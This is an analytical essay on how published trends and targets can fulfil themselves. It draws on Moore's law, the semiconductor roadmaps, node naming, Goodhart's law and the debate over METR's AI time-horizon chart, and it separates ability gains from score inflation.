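# Self-Fulfilling Benchmarks: When a Trend Reflects the Test Rather Than Real Progress

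## What it means for a benchmark to fulfil its own trend

A benchmark fulfils its own trend when publishing the trend, or a target based on it, helps cause the scores that later confirm it. Economists were already worried about such forecasts in the 1920s. The same problem now arises in benchmarks for chips, supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI), where developers know the tests in advance and stand to gain or lose money and reputation from the results.

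Suppose a group of researchers writes a set of hard questions and keeps mostly those that the best current AI model gets wrong, so that the model scores 5%. They announce that next year's models may score about 50%. A year later, a new model scores 45%, and its developer reports the 40-point rise as progress. The higher score doesn't establish how much better the new model is at the kind of problem the questions represent, or whether the announcement helped cause the rise.

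### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The construct is the ability or quality that the makers of a test want to measure. They often assume that the score reflects the construct without checking. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of new mathematics problems that experts wrote and kept private. Its makers claimed that the problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replied that this may well be true for humans, but nobody had shown it for language models, and because only the final numerical answer counts, a model can reason badly and still get the mark. Higher scores cannot settle the dispute, since a model with insight and a model with very good shortcuts would both achieve them. Fodor also concluded that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to general ability. This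 argument doesn't support such a strong claim, because an untested link between score and construct may still turn out to be a good one.

A trend is a line through the scores of successive systems. When the measure grows exponentially, people usually summarize the trend by its doubling time, the time the measure takes to double. One such trend in AI tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. A target is a future value of a measure that people plan for or are judged against. A trend can become a target without anyone deciding that it should, as happened with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

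A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. The trend line then goes flat regardless of what the systems can do, so researchers write a harder test on which current systems fail again, and the pattern in the invented case above repeats.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes "the originally false conception come true". In his parable, a rumour of insolvency spreads about a sound bank in 1932, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. By contrast, predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Merton thought the aftermath of a self-fulfilling prophecy was especially harmful, because the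 prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) defines this more strictly. Someone believes that a thing has some property, acts on the belief, and the action causes the thing to have that property. A teacher fulfils a prophecy if she expects great things of a pupil, therefore teaches him better, and he learns more as a result. If she only imagines that he has learned more, that is confirmation bias. Biggs added that at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of events and think that the belief merely reflects the facts. The test is counterfactual, meaning that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Experimenters have tested this in schools by telling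 teachers that a few pupils, actually chosen at random, had unusual potential, and then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Researchers cannot randomly assign published trends to industries, so for benchmarks they mostly have to infer the counterfactual.

Biggs's condition is that the thing itself must change, so whether the prophecy in the invented case fulfilled itself depends on what it predicted. A score of 45% bears out the prediction that "the score will reach about half", however the developer got there, but the prediction that "models will be able to solve about half of problems like these" may still be false. People who cite the chart tend to mean the claim about ability, but their evidence is for the claim about the score.

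In 2006, Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, drew a related distinction between an economic model that describes a market without affecting it and one that traders use until prices move closer to those the model predicts. He called the second case "Barnesian performativity", a term that Biggs lists among the later names for Merton's idea. Similarly, a trend line only describes an industry until the industry's members use it to guide their decisions.

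Machine learning has a formal version of the same thought, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Ordinary statistical learning takes for granted that data come from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model that someone deploys:

data ~ D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. For a published trend, θ is the forecast and D(θ) is the distribution of results after people have read it. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the forecast has no influence on the results, as with Halley's comet.

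A forecast that influences its own outcome can still be exactly right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, traced the argument to work published in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome it leads to, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must touch the diagonal at some point, where ŷ = R(ŷ).

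Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a forecast ŷ leads to the result R(ŷ) = 0.2 + 0.6ŷ. A forecaster who publishes 50% will see 50% and look prescient, but if she had published 20%, the result would have been 32%. Her forecast was right, but its accuracy doesn't show how much it influenced the result. In machine learning, the corresponding points are those where a model looks optimal on the data that its own deployment generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these points to echo chambers.

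The argument requires continuity, and most later work made the stronger assumption that outcomes respond weakly and smoothly to predictions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops that assumption and allows D to jump. Jumps seem likely wherever a target has a threshold. For example, a laboratory may work hard to meet a forecast of 50% by a deadline but ignore a forecast of 80% because it seems out of reach.

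### Splitting a change in score

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show how to take such an outcome apart. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data from D, and let φ be the model in use before θ. Then the error of θ after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error in the world as it stood. Reducing this error is what they call learning. The bracketed term is the change in error that comes from changing the world, which they call steering. The equation is a tautology, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it is useful because it leads us to ask how the new model would have done under the old conditions.

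A change in a benchmark score can be split in the same spirit:

change in score = ability + counting + items + preparation + reporting

*Ability* is the part of a trend that comes from systems being better at the construct. *Counting* is the part that comes from changes in what earns a point: the scoring rule, the number of attempts, or the harness (the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits). *Items* is the part that comes from item selection, the choice of which questions enter the test, such as keeping only those that current systems fail.

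*Preparation* is test-specific work that raises the score on one test by more than it raises the ability the test stands for. Only the excess belongs in this term. Fodor notes a parallel in human IQ testing, where coaching improves performance on the coached task but makes the test a worse predictor of performance elsewhere. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, also belongs here, and it can happen by accident. *Reporting* is the effect of who grades the answers and who decides which results to publish.

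The 40 points of the invented case might break down as follows. All the numbers are made up.

| Situation | Score | Points added | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, published result | 5% | | |
| Old model, run again on the same questions | 11% | 6 | items |
| New model with no special preparation, one attempt per question | 29% | 18 | ability |
| The same model after training aimed at this test | 35% | 6 | preparation |
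| Any success in eight attempts now earns the point | 42% | 7 | counting |
| The developer grades doubtful answers and publishes its best run | 45% | 3 | reporting |

The score rises in the second row even though the model and the questions are the same as in the first. The researchers kept questions because the old model had failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck. On a second run, the model gets some of those questions right.

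In this example, 18 of the 40 points are ability and the other 22 are score inflation, the part of a score gain that does not appear on a different test of the same ability. One way to check this is with a parallel test, which follows the recipe of the old test but uses questions no system has seen. Under the original rules and with outside graders, it should show a gain of about 18 points. The difference affects forecasts based on the trend. Starting from 45%, scores would reach 100% in under a year and a half at 40 points a year, but in about three years at 18 points a year.

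The split has no single right answer, because the terms interact. Suppose we give both models eight attempts before comparing them, and this raises the old model's score from 11% to 15% and the unprepared new model's from 29% to 35%. Ability then accounts for 20 points instead of 18. An analyst has to say which conditions stay fixed, just as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have to name φ. A chart can also understate progress, because the terms can be negative. For example, stricter grading and faulty questions that count correct answers as wrong both lower scores.

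A benchmark target can raise reported scores in several ways. It can attract money and talent to the underlying problem, which may improve ability. It can also lead people to loosen the scoring rule, choose convenient questions, train for the test or publish only the best run. Any of these can make the scores follow the predicted trend, but only a gain in ability means the predicted progress has happened.

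### What Goodhart's law leaves out

The tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is used as a target is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), traces it to the early 1970s, when central banks began using money supply targets to guide policy. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a stable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation. He also gave a warning about reporting, remarking that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met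 it, and may ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the figures.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. Under the American psychologist Donald Campbell's related law, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular test questions. Such lessons inflate scores and use up time in which pupils might have learned something.

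These laws give good grounds for suspicion, but they do not identify which term has moved. Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people have stretched Goodhart's law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest scores also selects for luck, because a score is ability plus noise. Publishing the best of many runs works this way.
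- Extremal: the measure moves into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: an intervention changes the relationship itself. In the plainest case a teacher simply alters the marks.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. The standard story is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

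The remedies differ accordingly. Repeated runs deal with luck, and they do nothing about altered marks.

Nor does a worse measure imply a lack of real gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, made this precise. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and they represent optimisation as selection of cases with M above a threshold m that keeps rising. Take G and ξ to be normally distributed and independent, with variances a and b, and a larger than b. The expected value of the goal among the selected cases then approaches

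a / (a + b) × m

With a = 3 and b = 1, about three quarters of a very high score reflects the goal. As selection gets harsher, the goal keeps rising without limit, but the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls towards zero. The top systems' scores are then almost useless for telling which of them is more able. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The measure is no longer a good one, as we would expect from Strathern's sentence, but the top systems are still far better than those below the threshold.

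Under other assumptions, harsher selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. This happens when extreme discrepancies are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the strong form. The model is simple, since people only select among existing cases and nobody rewrites the questions or trains for them. Even so, pressure on a measure can lead to anything from large real gains to none, depending on how the discrepancy behaves, and an observer cannot determine that from the published scores alone.

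## How a published target can speed up the work

Computer chips are the best-documented case in which a published trend may have helped cause real gains. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. People have since reworded this prediction, known as Moore's law, several times, but transistors did get smaller and cheaper for about fifty years. How much the prediction itself sped this up remains an open question.

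Several people who worked on chips thought Moore's law drove much of the progress it predicted. Moore said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew that "if they don't move that fast, they fall behind". Carver Mead, who is usually credited with naming the law, told an audience in 1992 that "it's about vision, it's about what you're allowed to believe". Chris Mack, who spent three decades in lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon), came to much the same view in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

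Some of these witnesses stood to gain if people believed the law. According to Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore designed it as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded. Intel could only keep to the schedule if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. Moore apparently understood and wanted this effect, whereas the depositors at Merton's bank didn't know they were causing the failure they feared. The case still fits Biggs's definition if enough suppliers and competitors believed the trend was simply a fact about technology.

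### How the chip roadmaps worked

In the mid-1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in the chip market. American companies responded in 1987 with SEMATECH, a research consortium with an annual budget of $200 million, half of it from the Defense Department. In 1992 their trade association sponsored a first technology roadmap. The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) followed in 1994. In 1998 Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2015. In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Irei examined the published editions to find out what effect they had.

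Each edition started from dates. The 1994 table gave the year manufacturers would first ship each generation of DRAM, the standard memory chip, and the size of its smallest features. Engineers call each generation a node. A 64-megabit chip with features of 350 nanometres (billionths of a metre) was due in 1995, and a 256-megabit chip at 250 nanometres in 1998. Capacity would keep quadrupling every three years, reaching 64 gigabits at 70 nanometres in 2010.

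Eight groups of specialists then worked out what they had to achieve by each date in their own fields, including lithography, wiring, packaging, and design and testing. They could be fairly precise because Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues had published a scaling rule in 1974. If all the dimensions of a transistor shrink to 0.7 of their former length and the voltage falls in proportion, the transistor takes up half the area and switches faster, while using the same power per unit of area. A date for a node therefore implied a voltage, a line width and many other numbers years in advance.

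The groups entered these numbers in tables and coloured each cell by readiness. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one. A block of red cells became known as the "redbrick wall".

Who was expected to work on a problem also depended on how far off it was. Companies were to pay for work on the next two generations themselves. For the two after that, where several methods looked possible but unproven, they would share the research with universities and others. The fifth generation, up to fifteen years away, was left mostly to universities, government laboratories and consortia. Contributors revised the whole roadmap about every two years.

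No one was responsible for meeting the roadmap's targets. The roadmap had no budget or plan for carrying it out, and its contributors gave little thought to whether customers would want the chips. It could influence the work only through what companies expected of one another. A lithography machine for a new node is of little use without the materials, inspection tools and design software for the same node, and its maker has to invest in it years before these exist.

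Suppose, with invented numbers, that a node needs eight suppliers, and each thinks that any other supplier has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, the chance that all seven others will be ready is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If a completed node pays back 1.5 times what a supplier spent, and an incomplete one pays nothing, investing makes sense only when the chance that all the other suppliers invest is above two thirds. When each supplier is 90% confident in each of the others, the chance is lower than that, so they all wait. If that confidence rises to 99%, the chance becomes 93% and they all invest, though the engineering problems are the same. A public schedule that the suppliers helped write, and that they know the others are reading, could plausibly raise confidence by that much.

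In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) thinks expectations worked in a similar way long before there was a roadmap. He describes Moore's law up to the 1980s as perhaps a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism", in which companies kept to the timetable because they believed all their competitors would, even though it probably wasn't the most profitable one for them in isolation. In the 1990s, the industry began to set the timetable deliberately.

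### How well the targets held

Irei followed the target for DRAM cell area through successive editions. The table below compares some of these targets with the area that a later edition gave for its own year, which should be close to what factories were then making. Areas are in square micrometres, and larger is worse.

| Year | Earlier target | Size in that year's edition | Larger than target by |
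|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.060 (set in 2001) | 0.082 | 37% |
| 2005 | 0.038 (set in 2001) | 0.0514 | 35% |
| 2007 | 0.025 (set in 2001) | 0.0277 | 11% |
| 2013 | 0.0041 (set in 2001) | 0.0047 | 15% |
| 2017 | 0.0025 (set in 2003) | 0.00265 | 6% |
| 2017 | 0.0013 (set in 2011) | 0.00265 | 104% |

The 2013 row is the most impressive. In 2001, the cell planned for 2013 was behind the redbrick wall. The plan was to shrink the cell about 33-fold in twelve years, and the industry managed about 29-fold. Irei credits the early warning. The tables showed in 2001 that shrinking the existing design would not be enough, so researchers started looking for alternatives at once, found a radically different transistor structure by 2007, and had it in production barely in time. This is probably the best evidence that the roadmap had an effect, though more through its list of unsolved problems than through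 its dates.

The two rows for 2017 suggest that ambitious targets don't speed up the industry by themselves. After the breakthrough of 2007, contributors moved the targets to earlier dates, and by 2011 they were asking for a cell of 0.0013 by 2017. The actual cell was twice that size, close to the 2003 edition's target. Similarly, the industry had expected extreme ultraviolet lithography as early as 2004, but it still wasn't ready when Mack wrote his article in 2015, and chipmakers had to print their finest patterns in two passes, which took twice as long.

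### The two-year cycle of the 1990s

People who think the target mattered usually point to the second half of the 1990s, when the gap between nodes fell from three years to two. Each node halves the area of a component, so shrinkage alone had been raising the number of components per unit of area by about 26% a year. On a two-year cycle, that rate rose to about 41%.

Bill Spencer of International SEMATECH, as the consortium was by then called, described the change in a talk summarized in the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002). He found no obvious reason why the industry had chosen two years, except that a group of companies had discussed it and decided it was possible and therefore desirable. Equipment suppliers then had to produce a new generation of machines every two years. The consortium's members accounted for 50–60% of the world's chip business, so suppliers had good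 reason to take their schedule seriously.

The order of events is awkward for this story, though. The 1994 roadmap still had three-year gaps and scheduled the 250-nanometre node for 1998, but by the account of both Spencer and Flamm it arrived a year early. Only in 1997 did the roadmap move to a two-year gap, for the 180-nanometre node, which came on time in 1999. The 1999 edition then went back to a longer gap, and the industry ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001. Write ŷ for the published gap in years and R(ŷ) for the actual one, as in the earlier example of a forecast that affects its own outcome. The three cases give

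R(3) = 2, R(2) = 2, R(3) = 2

On this evidence the published number made no difference.

Three cases are very few, and the first depends on which product is used to date a node. Irei's list of microprocessors dates the 350-nanometre generation to March 1995 and the 250-nanometre generation to January 1998, a gap of 34 months. The next two gaps were 21 months each. By these dates the speed-up began only after the 1997 roadmap had called for it, which is what we'd expect if the target caused it. The third case is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out an effect of expectations either. Companies may have planned around what they thought their competitors would do, regardless of the latest edition. SEMATECH had adopted faster introduction of new technology as a goal in 1992, before any roadmap included a two-year gap.

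Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordinating the research from the effect of announcing the targets. An announcement by a large group of buyers could have given suppliers a credible reason to believe that the cycle was about to speed up, and that belief could have made it speed up. Irei also concludes that cause and effect are hard to demonstrate.

### What the faster cycle did to prices

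The economist Dale Jorgenson gave the shorter cycle an important place in the American growth revival of the late 1990s. Jorgenson (2001) traced the sudden steepening in the fall of chip prices to the move from three years to two. Flamm agreed that the move mattered, but calculated how much of the price fall it could explain. He starts from an identity:

cost per component = (cost per area of silicon × area per chip) / components per chip

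The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed about the same from one DRAM generation to the next, while the number of components per chip quadrupled. Because each component was half the size, the chip would have doubled in area, but clever design kept the increase to a factor of about 1.4. The cost per component therefore fell to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous level. With three years between generations, that is a fall of about 30% a year, which matches the record for 1974 to 1995. With two years between generations, it is 41% a year. In the later paper *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm put the long-run fall in the cost of manufacturing a transistor at 20 to 30% a year for as long as the progression lasted.

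Actual prices fell much faster than 41% a year. DRAM prices fell by 64% a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and Intel's microprocessor prices fell by about 62% a year over a slightly longer period. Flamm attributed the extra decline to temporary causes such as swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives, and concluded that such rapid falls could not last.

The years before the drop support him. From 1991 to 1995 DRAM prices fell by only 12% a year, and Spencer recalled that memory makers earned large profits until overcapacity set in and prices collapsed. Over both periods together, prices fell by an average of about 38% a year, which is between Flamm's figures for the slow and the fast cycle. Anyone who judged the new target's effect from the price chart alone would have badly overestimated it, because much of the apparent speedup was a fall in profit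 margins.

### Whether chips would have improved as fast anyway

Jorgenson attributed the shorter cycle to intensifying competition in the chip market, not to the roadmap. Flamm mentions the Korean companies, which had become major producers, and the Taiwanese, which were catching up quickly. American companies had reason to introduce new technology sooner, with or without a published schedule.

Competition is partly a rival explanation for the faster pace and partly the reason a published target works, because in Flamm's account a target only affects companies if they fear being late. Competition alone can't explain why so many separate suppliers managed to speed up at the same time. Public money is a weaker explanation, since the American government stopped funding SEMATECH in fiscal 1996, just as the pace was picking up.

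Demand grew as well. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $4.4 billion in 1975 to about $141 billion in 1995, according to the figures Spencer presented, and the mid-1990s brought a surge in demand for personal computers. This matters because many products get cheaper as their makers gain experience. Under Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

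c = a · x^(−w)

Here c is the unit cost, x is the number of units made so far, and a and w are constants. If production grows exponentially, so that x = b · e^(gt), then

c = a · b^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

and the cost falls exponentially over time, just as in Moore's law. Nobody needs to have predicted anything.

Béla Nagy and colleagues tested such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using earlier cost and production data to forecast later values for 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by a simple exponential over time, and production tended to grow exponentially. Most of these industries had nothing like the chip roadmap, so a long exponential trend alone is not evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

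This finding means that regular progress need not have been planned, which removes the easiest argument for the roadmap's influence. It doesn't show whether chips would have improved at the same rate without the roadmap. If companies build more factories because of a target, they raise g, the growth rate of production, and under Wright's law costs then fall faster. A boom in personal computers would have the same effect.

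Moore's own record is another reason for caution. In 1975 he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years. Microprocessors roughly followed this, but DRAM chip capacity kept quadrupling every three years, or doubling every 18 months. If the published rate had been all that mattered, memory should have slowed too.

The chip industry's gains were real, and the roadmap very likely helped by exposing distant problems early and giving suppliers more confidence in one another. The claim that a published date cut the whole industry's cycle from three years to two has much less support.

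### The dispute over METR's chart

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, publishes a chart of the time horizons of successive AI models. When the chart came out in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and commentators soon compared it to Moore's law. One AI evaluator, who wrote a task for METR's test suite, has argued that the comparison is more accurate than people realize, because the chart both predicts progress in AI and helps to cause it.

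The evaluator's main evidence is how investors use the chart. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a prominent venture capital firm, wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, and they extrapolated METR's trend into the 2030s. The evaluator infers that the chart probably brought more venture funding into AI, since venture capitalists tend to follow one another. Two months earlier, an OpenAI employee had posted, perhaps half joking, that global stock markets now depended on the chart. The added funding could speed up progress even if laboratories didn't train on METR's tasks, although the evaluator suspects that some do aim for a higher time horizon.

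Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has responded to a similar worry, speaking only for himself. He accepts that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure without adding to the hype. But he says AI companies already believed that AI could soon help to build better AI, and were openly aiming for it, so the public and policymakers mainly learn from the chart what the companies already thought. If the chart mainly attracted investment in this goal, he would expect companies to be asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers to be choosing models by time horizon, and public or leaked roadmaps to include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. He doesn't think this is happening. An employee of a large AI developer added that hundreds of millions of users choose between products without knowing any benchmark results. He said developers do care about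 long tasks, but not because of METR's benchmark.

Kwa agrees that being able to plan for the next node probably sped up progress in chips, but thinks that planning for the next time horizon is much harder. He doesn't give his reasons, but Dennard's rule suggests one. An engineer who knew that the next node was 250 nanometres could work out the voltage and the line width. A supplier of data or computing equipment can't work out what to have ready from a horizon of 16 hours, or from OpenAI's dated goals for automating its own research, which are probably the nearest thing to a public roadmap in AI.

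This is a good argument against comparing METR's chart to the ITRS. It is weaker against the evaluator, whose argument requires only that investors believe the trend will continue and invest because of it. Moore's law seems to have influenced companies for more than twenty years before anyone wrote a roadmap. Kwa is asking whether investment is the chart's main effect, and he could be right about that even if the chart speeds up the work somewhat.

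The evaluator's case is also weak. Investors who cite a chart may have decided to invest for other reasons and used the chart only as an illustration. The chart cannot have caused the trend before it was published, which includes every model up to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At most, it has helped to keep the trend going or make it steeper.

A better test would be whether progress on long software tasks has sped up more than progress on equally profitable abilities that no famous chart tracks. Comparing the slope before and after March 2025 would not settle the question, because developers had strong commercial reasons to improve coding agents at the same time. Investment memos that tie the amount invested to the time horizon would support the evaluator, as would research plans that shift people or computing power after a METR release. If those documents mention the chart only in the introduction,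 Kwa is probably right.

The cleanest evidence would come from random errors in METR's estimates, which make some models look better or worse than they are. Suppose a more precise measurement later showed which estimates were too high. If the developers of those models, or the industry as a whole, had attracted more money after the inflated results than after unflattering results for equally good models, the chart itself would have had an effect, because the models' real ability could not explain the difference. The school experiments that Biggs described work on the same principle, using randomly chosen pupils. Such a study might miss a real effect, because there are only a few dozen models and many other influences on investment.

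## How a trend is kept by changing what is counted

A trend can also stay on its predicted line because people change what they plot, for example by switching to a different unit, a looser scoring rule or another kind of product. Moore's law kept its name through several such changes.

### The changing content of Moore's law

Moore's 1965 article was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of processing the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip. The cost per component therefore falls and then rises as components are added, and at any given time it is lowest at some number of components. Moore predicted that this number would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

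By 1975 Moore was explaining the trend through technology instead. Features were getting smaller, chips were getting bigger, and designers were wasting less of the area, which he called "cleverness". Intel was about to release a new kind of memory with almost no wasted space, so he expected the gains from cleverness to run out by about 1980, which is why he forecast a slower, two-year doubling. But the new memory failed because natural background radiation caused errors in it, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore's forecast was too high, though he had the new slope right. Because he had announced the slower rate before anyone could see it in the data, the slowdown looked like another success for the same law.

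The products on the graph changed too. By the early 1980s people mostly applied the law to DRAM chips, which repeat one small cell many times and so hold many transistors for their size. Microprocessors have less regular designs and would have fallen below the line. When they became too important to leave out, people plotted their total transistor count or their speed in instructions per second instead of their density. Moore's 1995 paper used only memory chips and processors.

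Moore's 1975 graph also has a gap between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find any product from those years that came close to the limit of what factories could make. Since he wanted to plot that limit, it made sense to leave out simpler chips. But a graph made this way can't show a period in which products fell behind the limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labelled it as a count for "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce dropped that restriction, so readers could easily take it for a record of chips in general.

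These changes allowed doubling times of 12, 18, 24 and 26 months to all pass for Moore's law. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, every 24 months by 32, and every 26 months by about 25. One researcher fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. When he asked where the popular figure of 18 months came from, nobody could tell him.

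The progress was still real. Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that a transistor on a chip cost $30 in the early days, in 2015 dollars, and roughly a billionth of a dollar fifty years later. That is about 35 halvings, or one every 17 months, and cost per transistor means the same thing at both dates. Two endpoints can't show that the fall was steady, though, and steadiness is the part of the trend that depends most on the redefinitions. The redefinitions matter mainly for the law's first twenty years or so, because the two-year pace then held for almost two decades.

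Mack expected the meaning of Moore's Law to change once more. In what he calls Moore's Law 3.0, progress means adding new functions to chips, such as cameras and motion sensors, and transistors no longer get steadily cheaper. It is hard to think of a result that would contradict this version of the law.

### What a nanometre came to mean

Chipmakers once named each node after the memory chip it could produce. By the early 1990s they had switched to a length in nanometres. At the time, this was the actual length of a transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. It was also the half-pitch, half the distance from one metal line to the next. Each new node cut both lengths by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor.

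In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else to make transistors faster. At the 130-nanometre node, for example, gates were only 70 nanometres long, according to an extract in Dataweek. EDACafe (2020) quotes the later history from the IRDS, the roadmap that succeeded the ITRS. Under pressure from marketing, companies first based the node's name on an average of half-pitch and gate length, and some later used gate length alone. Eventually they set each new name at 70% of the previous one.

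The last rule is easy to check. Starting from 130 and multiplying by 0.7 nine times gives

91, 64, 45, 31, 22, 15, 11, 7.5, 5.3

The chip industry named its successive nodes 90, 65, 45, 32, 22, 14, 10, 7 and 5. A graph of these names by generation is close to a perfect exponential, and would have been regardless of what the factories achieved.

None of the main dimensions of the transistors in Intel's 22-nanometre node, introduced in 2011, was 22 nanometres. They had 26-nanometre gates, a 40-nanometre half-pitch and 8-nanometre-wide fins (the thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current), according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who was working on a replacement for node names, told the magazine that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning".

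He was right about lengths, but a newer name still usually meant a denser chip. According to WikiChip, gate length stopped shrinking at around the 45-nanometre node and even grew after the 32-nanometre one, while Intel's switch to fins let transistor density keep rising. Customers couldn't tell from the name how much denser a new chip was.

Sometimes a manufacturing process got a new name although its chips were no denser. TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess* carries an Intel editorial complaining that some companies had moved to a new name with little or no increase in density. Intel had an interest in saying so, because its rivals' names were making its own technology look old. But Gwennap's *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial for the analysis firm TechInsights, describes a clearer case, in which the two leading contract chipmakers, Samsung and TSMC, let customers who were using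 5-nanometre technology advertise it as a "4nm" process.

Engineers have proposed several replacements. One, which Gargini favours, starts with the smallest distance between neighbouring gates and the smallest distance between neighbouring metal lines. *The Node Is Nonsense*, another printing of the Spectrum article, explains that their product is a good estimate of the least area a transistor can take up. The label adds the number of layers of transistors, since chipmakers will have to stack them once they can't shrink them further. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 462 If Not a Node Then What* (2020) works this out for a 5-nanometre chip, which would be G48M36T1. The least area is then

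48 × 36 = 1,728 square nanometres

A square with 5-nanometre sides would have an area of 25.

Intel's editorial objects that this product ignores how well designers arrange transistors into working circuits. Another proposal, the LMC metric, gives separate densities for logic, memory and the connections between them. Its authors, quoted by AIwire (2020), accepted that companies may keep their own labels for marketing and hoped engineers would use the metric alongside them.

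### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

By the 2020s Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was presenting a trend as the successor to Moore's law. It was called Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on the company's blog, described a thousandfold gain in ten years in how fast a single chip can run AI models. The figure comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. He plotted seven chips, from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion, and split the gain into four factors.

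| Factor | Gain | What changed | Which work benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | Numbers of 8 bits instead of 32 | Models that tolerate coarse numbers |
| Instructions | 12.5× | One instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers | Work that consists mostly of matrix multiplication |
| Process | 2.5× | Moves from the 28-nanometre to the 5-nanometre node | Nearly all work |
| Sparsity | 2× | The chip skips multiplications by zero | Models with enough zeros in the right places |

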